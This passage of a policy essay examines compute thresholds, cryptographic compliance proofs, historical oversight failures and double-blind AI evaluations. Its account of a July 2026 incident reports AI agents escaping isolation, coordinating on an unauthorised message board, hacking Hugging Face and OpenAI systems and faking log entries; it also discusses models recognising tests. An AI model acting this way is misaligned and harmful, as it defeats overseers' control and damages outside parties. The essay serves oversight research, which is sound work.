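3. The stronger player plays 25,000 games against itself.
4. The developer trains the model to predict the moves that the stronger player chose, and starts again with the improved model.

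Ord thinks language models' abilities might grow explosively if developers could make this loop work across many subjects. Much of the loop's compute goes into playing, which is inference done during a training run. The EU's wording seems broad enough to include that compute. The proof protocol of June 2026 doesn't cover reinforcement learning, so for now a developer that trained this way would have to report its compute figure without a proof.

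### Learning from a stronger model

Run C in the earlier example used only 2 × 10^24 FLOP because it learned from the outputs of a model that had used 5 × 10^26. The EU counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, so its total would be slightly higher than California's. Producing one token takes roughly two operations per parameter. If the larger model had 405 billion parameters and generated 100 billion tokens for the smaller one, that would take about 8 × 10^22 FLOP, adding 4 percent to run C's total. The 5 × 10^26 FLOP that made the larger model good enough to learn from still doesn't count.

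Pistillo and Villalobos, as Ansari summarises them, list four ways a developer can reach leading abilities while staying under a training threshold. It can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of existing models, expand an existing model, or use unusually large amounts of compute for inference. In the first three, much of the training has already been done.

Lawmakers could add the larger model's training compute to the smaller one's. But many developers now train on some AI-written text, and adding 5 × 10^26 to each of their totals would push almost every small model over the threshold. The rule would need to apply the addition only above a minimum share of AI-written data, which would give developers a reason to stay just below that share. Erben and colleagues expect this to keep happening, because each definition of cumulative compute encourages designs that meet its wording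 but not its purpose.

### Is a rough first screen enough?

Supporters of compute thresholds can accept most of this. Heim and Koessler argue only that training compute is currently the most suitable way to identify general-purpose models that deserve further scrutiny. A regulator can then run more expensive tests on the few models above the threshold. Ansari, who is much more critical of thresholds, also thinks they are useful for identifying which models to examine further.

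This is a good defence of thresholds, but it doesn't fully justify letting developers reveal only that they passed. A first screen is useful because somebody looks more closely afterwards. A developer that proves it is below the limit gets no closer look, and the models the screen misses because of better algorithms or heavy inference are all below the limit.

EU law partly addresses this problem by letting the European Commission designate models below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. If a model is on sale to the public, anyone who tests it could provide evidence for designating it. The Commission wouldn't need access to the training run to notice that a small model was solving very hard problems. There may be no such evidence for a model that a company uses only internally.

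Erben and colleagues propose that regulators compare each model's test results with its reported compute and investigate models that do unusually well for the amount reported. They intend this to catch developers who under-report compute, but it would also find honest developers with better methods. A regulator told only that a model passed the compute rule couldn't make this comparison, because results that are ordinary for a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP would be very surprising for one trained with 10^23.

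Supporters also say that the public learned about all these changes from open research, without any inspections. This is largely true. When Ord wrote about inference scaling, his main evidence was a chart published by OpenAI, which showed how its o1 model improved on a mathematics competition with more reinforcement learning and with more inference. DeepSeek also published details of its methods.

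However, Ord's other evidence included press reports that quoted unnamed employees on the disappointing returns from larger pre-training runs, and court documents from a copyright case against Meta. Erben and colleagues based much of their advice on limited data and informal conversations with employees. They write that, among the companies with reasoning models, only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or how it divided its compute. If they had seen how each company split its compute, they might have noticed the shift to post-training earlier. Regulators could learn about general trends from open research, but only after some company had decided to publish, and companies may become less willing to do so as competition increases.

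### Who can change the number

Revising a compute limit keeps it current only if lawmakers act quickly enough. Article 51(3) of the EU Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. It does so through a delegated act, which changes details of a law without reopening the whole text. The European Parliament and the member states then have three months to object, and can extend that period by another three.

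The article gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that might call for changing the threshold. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same ability with fewer operations, which is a reason to lower it. More efficient hardware makes operations cheaper, so more developers cross the threshold, which may be a reason to raise it. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari points out that the Act has no formula for adjusting the threshold automatically.

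The regulatory news service MLex reported in July 2025 that France and Germany wanted to raise the AI Act's compute threshold to reduce the burden on local firms. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported revising the threshold and letting developers rebut the presumption that their models belong in the top group. The Commission planned to brief member states that September. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, citing an internal note that MLex had seen. Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months and that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update.

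The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the package postponed many duties for high-risk systems but kept the original timetable for the rules on general-purpose models. The Commission's text of the Act as of 27 July 2026 still gives the threshold as 10^25 and doesn't mark Article 51 as amended. The Commission's website still showed that version in late November, so the EU doesn't appear to have changed the threshold in 2026.

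A legal bulletin on Mondaq wrongly dates the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models to 18 July 2026, which could give the impression that something else changed that month. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) page gives the date as 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duties began to apply, and Erben and colleagues mentioned the guidelines in their 2025 study.

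California's legislature would have to pass another law to change its compute threshold of 10^26 operations. The Department of Technology's annual review can only recommend changes, and the first review is due by 1 January 2027, so this process has not yet altered the threshold.

The EU's negotiators settled on the text of the Act in December 2023. If the compute needed for a given ability has fallen by a factor of 3 each year since then, an ability that needed 10^25 FLOP in December 2023 will need about 3.7 × 10^23 by December 2026. The half-yearly reviews that Erben and colleagues recommend would limit the drift between reviews to a factor of about 1.7 at that rate, or about 7.7 if the compute needed fell by a factor of 60 each year. With annual reviews, the drift would reach a factor of 3 or 60, even if lawmakers acted on each review immediately.

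### Could proofs supply the figures for a revision?

Erben and colleagues want each review to consider how many models the threshold captures, how much recent models have improved, and any evidence of better algorithms. A regulator that received only passes and self-reports from developers above the threshold would know how many models it captures, but would need other sources to learn about model improvements and better algorithms.

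The earlier method of multiplying cryptographic commitments, which lets firms open a total without revealing its parts, could help here. The regulator would divide training compute into four ranges and choose a test of ability with a pass mark. For each model, the developer would make a row of four commitments, one for each range. If the model passed, the developer would commit to a 1 in the range that matched the model's compute and a 0 in the others. If the model failed, the developer would commit to a 0 in all four. The developer would prove that the row was correct using its committed compute figure and a proof of the model's score, which zkLLMPoT can produce for some tests. The regulator would multiply everyone's commitments for each range, and the developers would together open only the four totals.

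With invented numbers, two years of results might look like this:

| Models that passed the test, by training compute | This year | Next year |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^24 FLOP | 0 | 2 |
| 10^24 to 10^25 | 1 | 5 |
| 10^25 to 10^26 | 6 | 4 |
| Above 10^26 | 3 | 4 |

One of the ten models with the ability is under the EU threshold this year, and seven of the fifteen are next year. A regulator would have good grounds to revise the rule without knowing any one developer's compute or score. The ranges are too wide to distinguish a rate of 3 times a year from one of 10 times a year. Narrower ranges would do that, but with so few models, many would contain only one, and competitors could often guess whose it was.

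As with any proof about committed figures, poor estimates and undeclared models would distort the totals. The smallest models might be the most informative, but their developers have the least legal reason to take part. The regulator would have to specify how much inference a model may use during the test, since a model that fails with a little inference could pass with a lot. It could run the test at an ordinary level and again at 100 times that level, and track how the gap changed from year to year. Once nearly every model passed, the regulator would need a harder test, which would break the comparison with earlier years.

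Proofs like these could therefore give a regulator much of the information it needs to raise or lower a compute threshold. They would be less useful for predicting how much the threshold will need to change next time, because the totals wouldn't show why small models had improved. The small models could have learned from larger ones, or their developers could have found a better training method. Researchers usually separate such causes with ablation studies, in which they retrain a model with one change left out and measure how much worse it gets. Erben and colleagues say these studies are prohibitively expensive at this scale, and ask whether regulators could set aside resources for a few of them. Developers probably already have some ablation results, which a regulator could request at a fraction of the cost, but developers would be especially reluctant to let competitors see them.

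## Whether dangers can be named in advance

Regulators usually know which harm they want to prevent before it happens, but to write a predicate they also have to know where it will arise and how it will show up. Lawmakers who set a compute threshold can expect it to become outdated as training methods improve, so they can schedule a review. They can't do that for a factory they have never heard of, or for a car that, unknown to them, has low emissions only in laboratory tests.

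Nuclear inspectors, car regulators, bank supervisors and, in July 2026, an AI company have each missed a serious problem they were supposed to prevent. How people eventually noticed these problems is some of the best evidence on whether a regulator needs more than a passing result.

### Iraq's undeclared uranium

Most countries have promised under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build nuclear weapons. They declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that none of it has gone missing. Before 1991, the material they inspected in Iraq included highly enriched uranium, which can fuel a bomb as well as the two research reactors that Iraq kept it for.

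The inspectors were in effect testing the predicate that Iraq had not diverted the material on its list. Iraq could pass this test while it enriched other uranium in secret. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear security, describes this as a "loophole" that put undeclared facilities outside the IAEA's reach. Being on site didn't help the inspectors much. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *IAEA Additional Protocol* places the hidden programme at Tuwaitha, the research centre that also housed the declared reactors.

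The IAEA learned about the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War and the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers there. The agency wrote in its *Bulletin* in 1992 that the press had speculated for years about secret work, but that it had no hard information itself. National governments held what little there was, and after the war they passed edited versions to the IAEA's Iraq team.

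Iraq's own declarations were of little use. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the one Iraq submitted on 27 April 1991 covered only material it had already declared. A second gave a fairly accurate account of the peaceful programme but left out the sites Iraq had built for weapons work.

The inspectors had to search for evidence on site. Iraqis had buried most of the enrichment equipment, dug it up again and moved it between sites by convoy. During the second inspection, guards kept the team waiting at the front gate of a military camp while a convoy tried to leave at the back. Inspectors photographed the convoy, and Iraqi personnel fired warning shots. From this and other evidence, the team concluded, as the IAEA reported in 1991, that Iraq had been secretly enriching uranium by electromagnetic separation, which uses magnets to sort atoms by weight.

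Even these powers left gaps in what the IAEA could confirm. Iraq maintained that it had worked on centrifuges, another way to enrich uranium, at Tuwaitha. The IAEA had long believed that the work took place at Rashdiya, in the northern suburbs of Baghdad, but could confirm this only in a later report.

The IAEA's member states responded by giving inspectors more information and access, rather than a longer list of things to count. The agency's board adopted the Additional Protocol on 15 May 1997, and a state can sign it in addition to its existing safeguards agreement. With both in force, the IAEA can draw a conclusion about "the absence of undeclared nuclear material and activities" as well as about the declared material.

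Existing law may have allowed some of this already. Between 1991 and 1993 the agency's governing bodies repeatedly affirmed that it had a right and a duty to check undeclared material too. The old rule was therefore broader than the checks inspectors carried out, and part of the problem was that they had no means of finding material that a state had not declared.

The new arrangement also has limits. The agency's conclusion that a state has no undeclared material is a judgement based on finding no sign of any, not a proof. Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* reports that the agency had reached this conclusion for 72 countries by the end of 2020. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counted 138 states with a protocol in operation a year later, and stresses that joining is voluntary. A state can also stop applying the protocol, as Iran did in February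 2021 after starting in January 2016.

### Volkswagen's clean laboratory results

American regulators certified diesel cars by running them on rollers in a laboratory through a fixed sequence of speeds. The sequence was public, so carmakers knew it in advance. The test was a predicate in the full sense, since a car passed if it emitted less than a set amount of each pollutant over the sequence.

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research nonprofit, paid a team at West Virginia University to measure what diesel cars emitted on ordinary roads. For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) fitted portable instruments to three cars and drove them around California on motorways, through cities and up and down hills. Their report did not name the cars, but later slides from the same research centre,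 CAFEE (2019), identified them. The pollutant in the table is nitrogen oxides (NOx), which contribute to smog and harm the lungs.

| Car | NOx on five road routes, compared with the US limit | NOx on the laboratory cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times the limit | 0.022 g/km, a pass |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 times the limit | 0.016 g/km, a pass |
| BMW X5 | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on hilly rural roads | Not part of the laboratory tests |

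The team also drove the Passat nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State. It averaged 0.26 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, which Thompson and colleagues give as six times the limit, so the limit was about 0.043. Both Volkswagens had passed the laboratory test easily, the Jetta at half that limit and the Passat at a little over a third. The Jetta emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much per kilometre on the road as in the laboratory.

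The researchers ruled out some innocent explanations. None of the cars showed a fault code. Diesels usually emit more NOx after a cold start, and the engines were warm during the road tests, so the road results should have been better, if anything. The Passat did meet the limit on flat stretches at a steady 120 kilometres an hour.

Thompson and colleagues did all this without seeing Volkswagen's software or speaking to its engineers. The grant was about $69,000, against a proposed budget of nearly $194,000. According to the slides, serendipity played "a major role". The researchers didn't accuse anyone of cheating, and they warned that their conclusions applied only to the three cars.

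It took people with legal powers to establish that an odd measurement was a violation. According to the slides, the California Air Resources Board, the state's pollution regulator, "carried the torch" from there. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reported that in September 2015, 16 months after the study, the US Environmental Protection Agency said the study had raised questions about Volkswagen's diesels. Volkswagen had programmed its cars to behave differently during tests.

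Regulators could correct the predicate in this case. The European Commission already had a working group drafting road tests for its car rules. Most of the organisations that supplied data for ICCT (2014), a larger study covering 15 diesel cars and 97 trips, belonged to that group. The new rules still set a pass-or-fail test for the same pollutant, but the car now had to pass on a real road.

Governments apparently already had evidence of a much wider problem. ICCT's *Reassessment of Excess NOx* reviewed about 1,400 tests that governments ran under controlled conditions. Emissions exceeded the level ICCT considers suspicious in 85 percent of the tests on cars built to the EU's Euro 5 standard, and in 77 percent of those on Euro 6 cars from before road testing. ICCT chose that level itself, and a suspicious reading doesn't prove that a manufacturer cheated.

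Cryptography would not have exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating. If the company had committed to its engine software and then proved that a car running it emitted 0.022 grams per kilometre on the test cycle, the proof would have been valid and the statement true. Letting the auditor choose the test after the commitment, as in zkLLMPoT, would stop a company from swapping in a cleaner car. But if engine software or an AI model can recognise a test, the regulator needs tests that look like ordinary use.

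### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of agents, copies of a model that each work through a task in many steps, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of them communicated anyway, on an unauthorised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

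A proof of compute use would have shown nothing unusual. The agents ran on existing models, so their compute didn't count towards the EU or California totals. Adding it would hardly have mattered. Wijk and colleagues write that most of the agents' records were very long, often many millions of tokens. Suppose that each of the 1,200 agents processed 10 million tokens on a model with 405 billion parameters, at two operations per parameter for each token (OpenAI has not published the sizes of its models):

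1,200 × 10^7 × 2 × 4.05 × 10^11 ≈ 10^22 FLOP

That is a thousandth of the EU threshold. Counting operations also can't distinguish an agent planning an attack from one solving its assigned task, because both do the same kind of arithmetic.

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to notice the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how the company detected the intrusion and worked out that an autonomous AI system was behind it. But eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* reports that the company had not determined which model powered the agents. OpenAI said later in July that the agents were its own.

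On 4 July, OpenAI's agents caused an outage in an internal system, and the company opened a security investigation the next day. It paused a number of evaluations, fixed a flaw and approved a restart on 7 July. The attack began four days later. So a company with complete access to its own systems had investigated a symptom and decided it was safe to continue. According to *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, a New York Times report in The Indian Express, the agents had been getting into one system after another for two months without anyone realising.

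People had to read the agents' records to find out what had happened. The three investigators received a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions, and they spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't query the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems themselves, but OpenAI gave them more data when they asked.

The investigators' findings depended heavily on how OpenAI selected the records. For the first two visits, it supplied about 285 transcripts found by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, it added 1,196 chosen by a simpler test, whether the agent had used the message board. The investigators then expanded and revised their report. For example, they had thought one recurring codeword was the name of a project phase, but discovered on the third visit that it was the name of an agent. Cotra told the New York Times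 that the team did not learn how the agents had organised themselves until its last day at OpenAI.

A filter written by people who already knew about the break-in returned only part of what happened, which is good evidence for looking at more than the answer to a question. The episode is weaker evidence that outsiders will understand what they see. The investigators spent about $400,000 in computing credits on AI agents to read the transcripts, and Wijk said the agents were often swayed by the reasoning in the records and called their analysis "very credulous".

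OpenAI also set the scope, which ended on 13 July. Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, the nonprofit where Greenblatt works. He told the New York Times that the cutoff left out what may have been the most important part, when agents broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure.

The investigation is also relevant to sealed records. Wijk and colleagues estimate that agents faked entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts. Every case they found was a small experiment and easy to spot. A commitment would have sealed the faked entries along with the real ones. If the system under investigation can write to its own log, the developer needs a second source, such as the network taps in Cankaya's design.

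On the other hand, early commitments would have settled one of the investigators' doubts. OpenAI collected the message board's contents on 20 July, after agents had gained control of the systems that held them. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents changed the messages, but can't rule it out. If OpenAI had published a fingerprint of the board every hour, the investigators could have checked.

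### After somebody named the danger

AI agents' rule-breaking during tests was not a complete surprise. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had recently documented dozens of earlier incidents across all the major AI companies. The scale and the cooperation stood out in July.

Once companies knew what to look for, they found many more cases. Common Dreams' *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents* attributes the figure in its title to Axios and its unnamed sources. The figure covers cases at OpenAI and Anthropic that researchers were still examining. The research lab Transluce reported from its own investigation that apparent OpenAI agents had tried and failed to hack the US Department of Education's website. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had interfered with that site and two other government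 sites, but said that none of these cases was a breach. It expects its review of past training runs and tests to take months, and the review is possible only because the company kept the records.

Outsiders may hear little about what such reviews find. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a think tank, warned in July that labs may not tell the authorities or the public about the incidents they identify. It cited an OpenAI employee who told Time magazine that related incidents had "been happening for a while". In *Autonomous hacks show gap in US frontier AI risk response*, Whitford (2026) identified a gap in how American lawmakers deal with serious incidents in testing and training that pose no imminent risk of catastrophe.

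No American official could have asked for the records as METR did. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, wrote that no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate. As far as they knew, the only people who examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent.

### Silicon Valley Bank and supervisors who could see

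Supporters of fixed rules can point to banking, where officials already have the kind of access that Arnold and Llerena want for AI. Supervisors can read a bank's internal records, question its managers and order it to fix what they find. The Federal Reserve was the main federal supervisor of Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, then the second-biggest bank failure in American history. The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose, and depositors rushed to withdraw their money.

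In April 2023, the Federal Reserve published a review of its own conduct before the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank (Federal Reserve, 2023). It blamed the bank's directors and managers first, but also found that its supervisors hadn't fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew, and hadn't done enough to get the vulnerabilities they did identify fixed. Michael Barr, who led the review, said that supervisors "failed to take forceful enough action" (Zahn, 2023, *Federal Reserve says it 'failed' in run up to Silicon Valley Bank*).

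The supervisors' first failing resembles a difficulty in the METR investigation, where people who had the records took time to understand them. The second shows that finding a fault and correcting it are separate jobs. A pass-or-fail rule helps with correction. If a bank must hold enough cash to cover a month of heavy withdrawals and doesn't, it has broken the law, and the supervisor needn't persuade anyone that the problem is serious.

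Silicon Valley Bank had faced weaker rules of that kind. According to KQED, the review found that changes adopted in 2019 had exempted all but the biggest banks from strict scrutiny, and that a shift towards less assertive supervision had let problems worsen. RegReport's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023) quotes the review's conclusion that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made the bank more resilient.

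Barr had some reason to stress the 2019 changes, because his predecessor, Randal Quarles, had overseen them. But his criticism of supervisors is more believable, because they had been working under him since July 2022.

### What people had named and what they had missed

In all four cases, someone had already named the harm in general terms. Officials worried about nuclear weapons, dirty exhaust and bank failures, and OpenAI intended its agents to stay isolated. But they were wrong about the details, which a predicate has to specify. The last column of the table gives a test that someone could have written once the problem was known.

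| Case | What the existing check covered | What it missed | A test that would catch it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Material the state had declared | Sites and material it had not declared | None that relies on the state's own list |
| Volkswagen | Emissions on a known laboratory cycle | Emissions in ordinary driving | Emissions stay under the limit on road routes |
| Hugging Face | Whether agents completed their tasks | Agents working together and attacking an outside company | No agent under test exchanges data with another agent or an outside machine |
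| Silicon Valley Bank | Capital and cash, under lighter rules for a bank of its size | Risks that grew faster than supervisors' understanding | A stricter cash requirement |

The Volkswagen case best supports fixed rules. Outsiders found the problem, regulators added a better test, and officials did not need a general licence to search carmakers' files.

Iraq is the worst fit for the idea that dangers can be named in advance. However much a state proves about the material it has declared, it does not show that its list is complete. Likewise, a developer's proofs about its declared training runs do not show that it has declared them all.

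The test for agents falls somewhere in between. OpenAI could have checked it automatically, but only on the channels it recorded. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents had also communicated in places their data didn't cover, although they think this was a small part of the communication.

In three of the four cases, the first sign came from outside the official checks: governments with intelligence on Iraq, a small university team and the victim of a hack. Supporters of minimal disclosure can reasonably say that people notice serious problems without regulators reading everyone's files. But Iraq's programme came to light only after a war, the emissions study depended partly on luck, and Hugging Face noticed the hack because it was the target.

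The outsiders also needed people with access or legal powers to complete the work. Inspectors had to enter Iraqi sites, regulators had to take up the emissions results, and investigators had to read the agents' records. This pattern fits sealed records quite well, but it doesn't show how often an outside signal will arrive.

Four cases can't show how often fixed tests fail. They are famous because something went wrong, and a rule that kept a dirty engine off the market or a weak bank out of trouble doesn't make the news. There may also be dangers that neither fixed tests nor open-ended searches have found.

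### How far the comparisons hold

A car is easier to check than a training run because the manufacturer sells thousands of identical copies, and anyone can hire one and drive it up a hill. Outsiders can also test a released AI model, but they don't have that access to a model that a company uses only internally. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran mostly on an internal model of this kind. Car regulators could also measure a pollutant in grams, but there is no comparable unit for a model's tendency to deceive.

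Nuclear inspectors deal with uranium, which can't be copied like a file. A state also needs large, specialised equipment to enrich it. Large training runs are similar in that they also leave physical traces that a search could look for. The similarity ends inside a declared data centre, where harmless and dangerous runs use the same chips and the finished model fits on a few drives.

The access that inspectors had in 1991 is an even worse guide. Iraq had lost a war, and the inspectors had the backing of the Security Council. No AI developer is in that position, and neither the United States nor China is likely to be. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, draws a more optimistic lesson from ordinary safety regulation. She told the New York Times that if outsiders can gain access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose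 makers also care about intellectual property, they should be able to gain access to AI systems too.

Bank supervision is probably the closest match for continuous oversight of AI, and Anthropic compared its embedded evaluators to resident bank inspectors. But people have centuries of experience of how banks fail, and even with that experience the Federal Reserve acted too late. A supervisor who sees a bank relying on nervous depositors knows what may follow, while an evaluator who sees an unusual pattern in a training run often doesn't know what it could lead to.

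AI agents also move faster than any of these. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Chris Painter, METR's president, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that the agents' speed and volume often make detailed human supervision impossible. American regulators had 16 months between the road study and their public case against Volkswagen. The agents posted their first message on the main board late on 8 July and were attacking Hugging Face by 11 July, so even someone who noticed the board immediately would have had less than three days to stop them.

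## What fuller disclosure costs

Investigators had to read OpenAI's records to understand the attack on Hugging Face. Supporters of minimal disclosure can accept that and still object to routinely giving regulators such records, because anyone who receives them could leak them, lose them to thieves or use them for another purpose. The harm would depend on which records leave the company and who ends up with them.

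### What is in a full record

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) lists what developers have reason to hide, including a model's weights (its parameters), its architecture, and the methods and data behind it. A record of a run on rented chips, or of a model already in use, could also contain cloud customers' work.

| Part of the record | Who loses if it leaks | How |
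|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer, then the public | A thief gets a model that cost tens of millions of dollars or more to train, and can strip out its safety training |
| Architecture and training methods | The developer | Competitors get the benefit of its research for nothing |
| Training data | People whose details are in it, and the developer | Private or harmful material spreads, and rivals get expensive human feedback |
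| Details of safeguards | Users and the public | Attackers learn how to get round them |
| Cloud customers' work | The customers | Their prompts, files or own models become known |

States can lose too, since a rival government might steal a model for its cyber or weapons abilities.

A developer's secrets vary enormously in size. The weights of a model with 405 billion parameters take up about 810 gigabytes, at two bytes each, while a description of a new training method might fit on a page. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms, including new architectures, halve the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months. A rival that picked up a year's worth of such improvements would need only about a third as much compute for the same performance. So a regulator could do a developer serious commercial harm by letting such methods reach a rival, even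 if it never held the weights.

Some of these losses deserve little sympathy. Bucknall and colleagues note that a developer may keep its training data private to avoid liability for copyright infringement, or hide which version of a model it sent for testing so that it can swap in a better-behaved one. Exposing this is part of a regulator's job. Cloud customers deserve more sympathy, because they may not know that anyone is examining the developer. Anthropic kept customer data away from METR's embedded staff, but a network tap in a shared data centre could pick up traffic from companies that have nothing to do with the investigation.

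### Regulators that lost data

Intruders spent about 20 months reading email at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises more than 1,000 American banks with over $16 trillion in assets, according to S&P Global. They got in through a service account with administrator privileges, the OCC (2025) told bank chiefs, and Microsoft noticed the suspicious activity in February 2025. They had access to more than 100 accounts and, according to Finextra's *Major US banks dial down information sharing with OCC after email hack*, more than 150,000 emails. According to The Record's *US banking regulator reports on ‘major’ cyber incident involving senior officials’ emails*, the regulator said the emails included "highly sensitive information" about the financial condition of banks it supervises.

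The intruders got this without breaking into any bank. Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan, BNY Limit Information Sharing With OCC After Hack* (2025) reports, citing unnamed sources, that JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon responded by no longer sending the regulator information electronically. The regulator said its on-site examiners kept the access they needed, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Hack Prompts Information Sharing Limits From Big Banks*. That is a good argument for examining sensitive material where it already is, as in Cankaya's closed facility, rather than collecting copies in an office.

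In March 2026, thieves stole data from the European Commission, which enforces the AI Act. They obtained a key to one of its cloud accounts through a tampered version of Trivy, a security tool, which the Commission had received as an ordinary software update. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, reports that the thieves got the key on 19 March and that the first alerts came on 24 March. The thieves took 340 gigabytes of data (91.7 compressed) from websites hosted for up to 71 EU bodies and departments, and a criminal group then published the files. Bloomberg Government's *European Commission's Data Stolen in Hack on AWS Account* (2026) reports that another incident a few months earlier may have exposed details about staff.

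This is weaker evidence than the bank case because the Commission's internal systems were unaffected, and the analysis has so far confirmed personal data such as names and email addresses, with no sign of companies' secrets. Still, 340 gigabytes is about two-fifths of the space that the 405-billion-parameter model's weights would take up.

Neither breach shows how often regulators lose data, and companies lose it too. But each extra copy adds risk. Suppose that every organisation holding a record has a 5 percent chance of a serious leak in a given year, and that these chances are independent. If the developer keeps the only copy, the risk is 5 percent. If ten regulators in different countries and American states also have copies, the chance of at least one leak is

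1 − 0.95^11 ≈ 43 percent

The 5 percent is invented, but the result would look bad for almost any plausible figure. That supports leaving records with the developer and letting regulators check them there. Government evaluators also know that their own security needs work. On 1 October 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) described recent security changes to its frontier evaluations and what remained to be done.

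### Hiding the test as well as the model

Evaluators also have information to protect. If a developer sees the test questions, the questions may end up in its next model's training data. If it learns how the evaluator scores answers, it can train the model specifically to score well. Some questions, such as those about weapons, could be dangerous if they reached people who would misuse them.

Bucknall and colleagues set this out formally. Let P_M be the information the developer wants to keep private and R_E the information the evaluator needs from the developer. Let P_E and R_M be the same things with the roles reversed. A mutual privacy problem exists when

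P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

The first condition holds if, for example, the evaluator needs to run its tests on weights that the developer won't release. The second holds if the developer wants to read the evaluator's code before it runs on those weights, and the evaluator wants to keep the code secret.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of 31 models. Until recently, according to *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), one side had to take the risk of disclosure, with either the evaluator handing over its questions or the developer handing over its weights.

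A secure enclave can hold both. In the method that Trask and colleagues describe:

1. One side rents a machine with an enclave. It can switch the machine off, but has no other special power over it.
2. Each side checks the chip's attestation of the software it has loaded.
3. If necessary, each side uploads a fake version of its model or test, so that the other can write code that fits.
4. The developer uploads its weights and code, and the evaluator uploads its questions and code. Either may black out parts of its code, provided that those parts use only operations from an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.
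5. Both sides review the code and approve it.
6. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to whoever the two sides have chosen.

The first trial, the demonstration that Harack describes, took place in 2024. OpenMined ran it with staff from Anthropic and the British institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues explain in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's private models, and five rows of a biology dataset for the institute's secret tests. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and participants spent the other 96 percent or so of the time writing and approving the computation. OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the trial didn't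 protect anyone's real secrets.

In August 2026 Google announced a trial in which two outside evaluators tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller commercial models, without seeing its weights. AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, tested it with unused questions from the AILuminate benchmark, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private set of questions. Google could not see the questions or the model's answers.

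The evaluators still had to trust Google quite a lot. An enclave is supposed to be safe unless the cloud provider and the chip maker work together to break it. Here Google was both the cloud provider and the model's owner, the company the evaluators wanted to hide their questions from. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation. AVERI could not inspect all the code that ran the model, because some of it was proprietary and removing it would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knew this when it accepted the arrangement. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild part of the operating system to check its fingerprint, because each build uses private signing keys.

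Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5 percent, a figure they take from Nvidia, which makes the chip. A frontier model would be harder to test. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a model with a trillion parameters need 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The 2024 team warned that the timing of messages between chips could then reveal information about the model, and nobody has yet shown a confidential test at that scale between two organisations with real secrets. Trask and colleagues now consider legal agreements and code review the main bottleneck. America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has signed a research agreement with OpenMined to work on such evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*.

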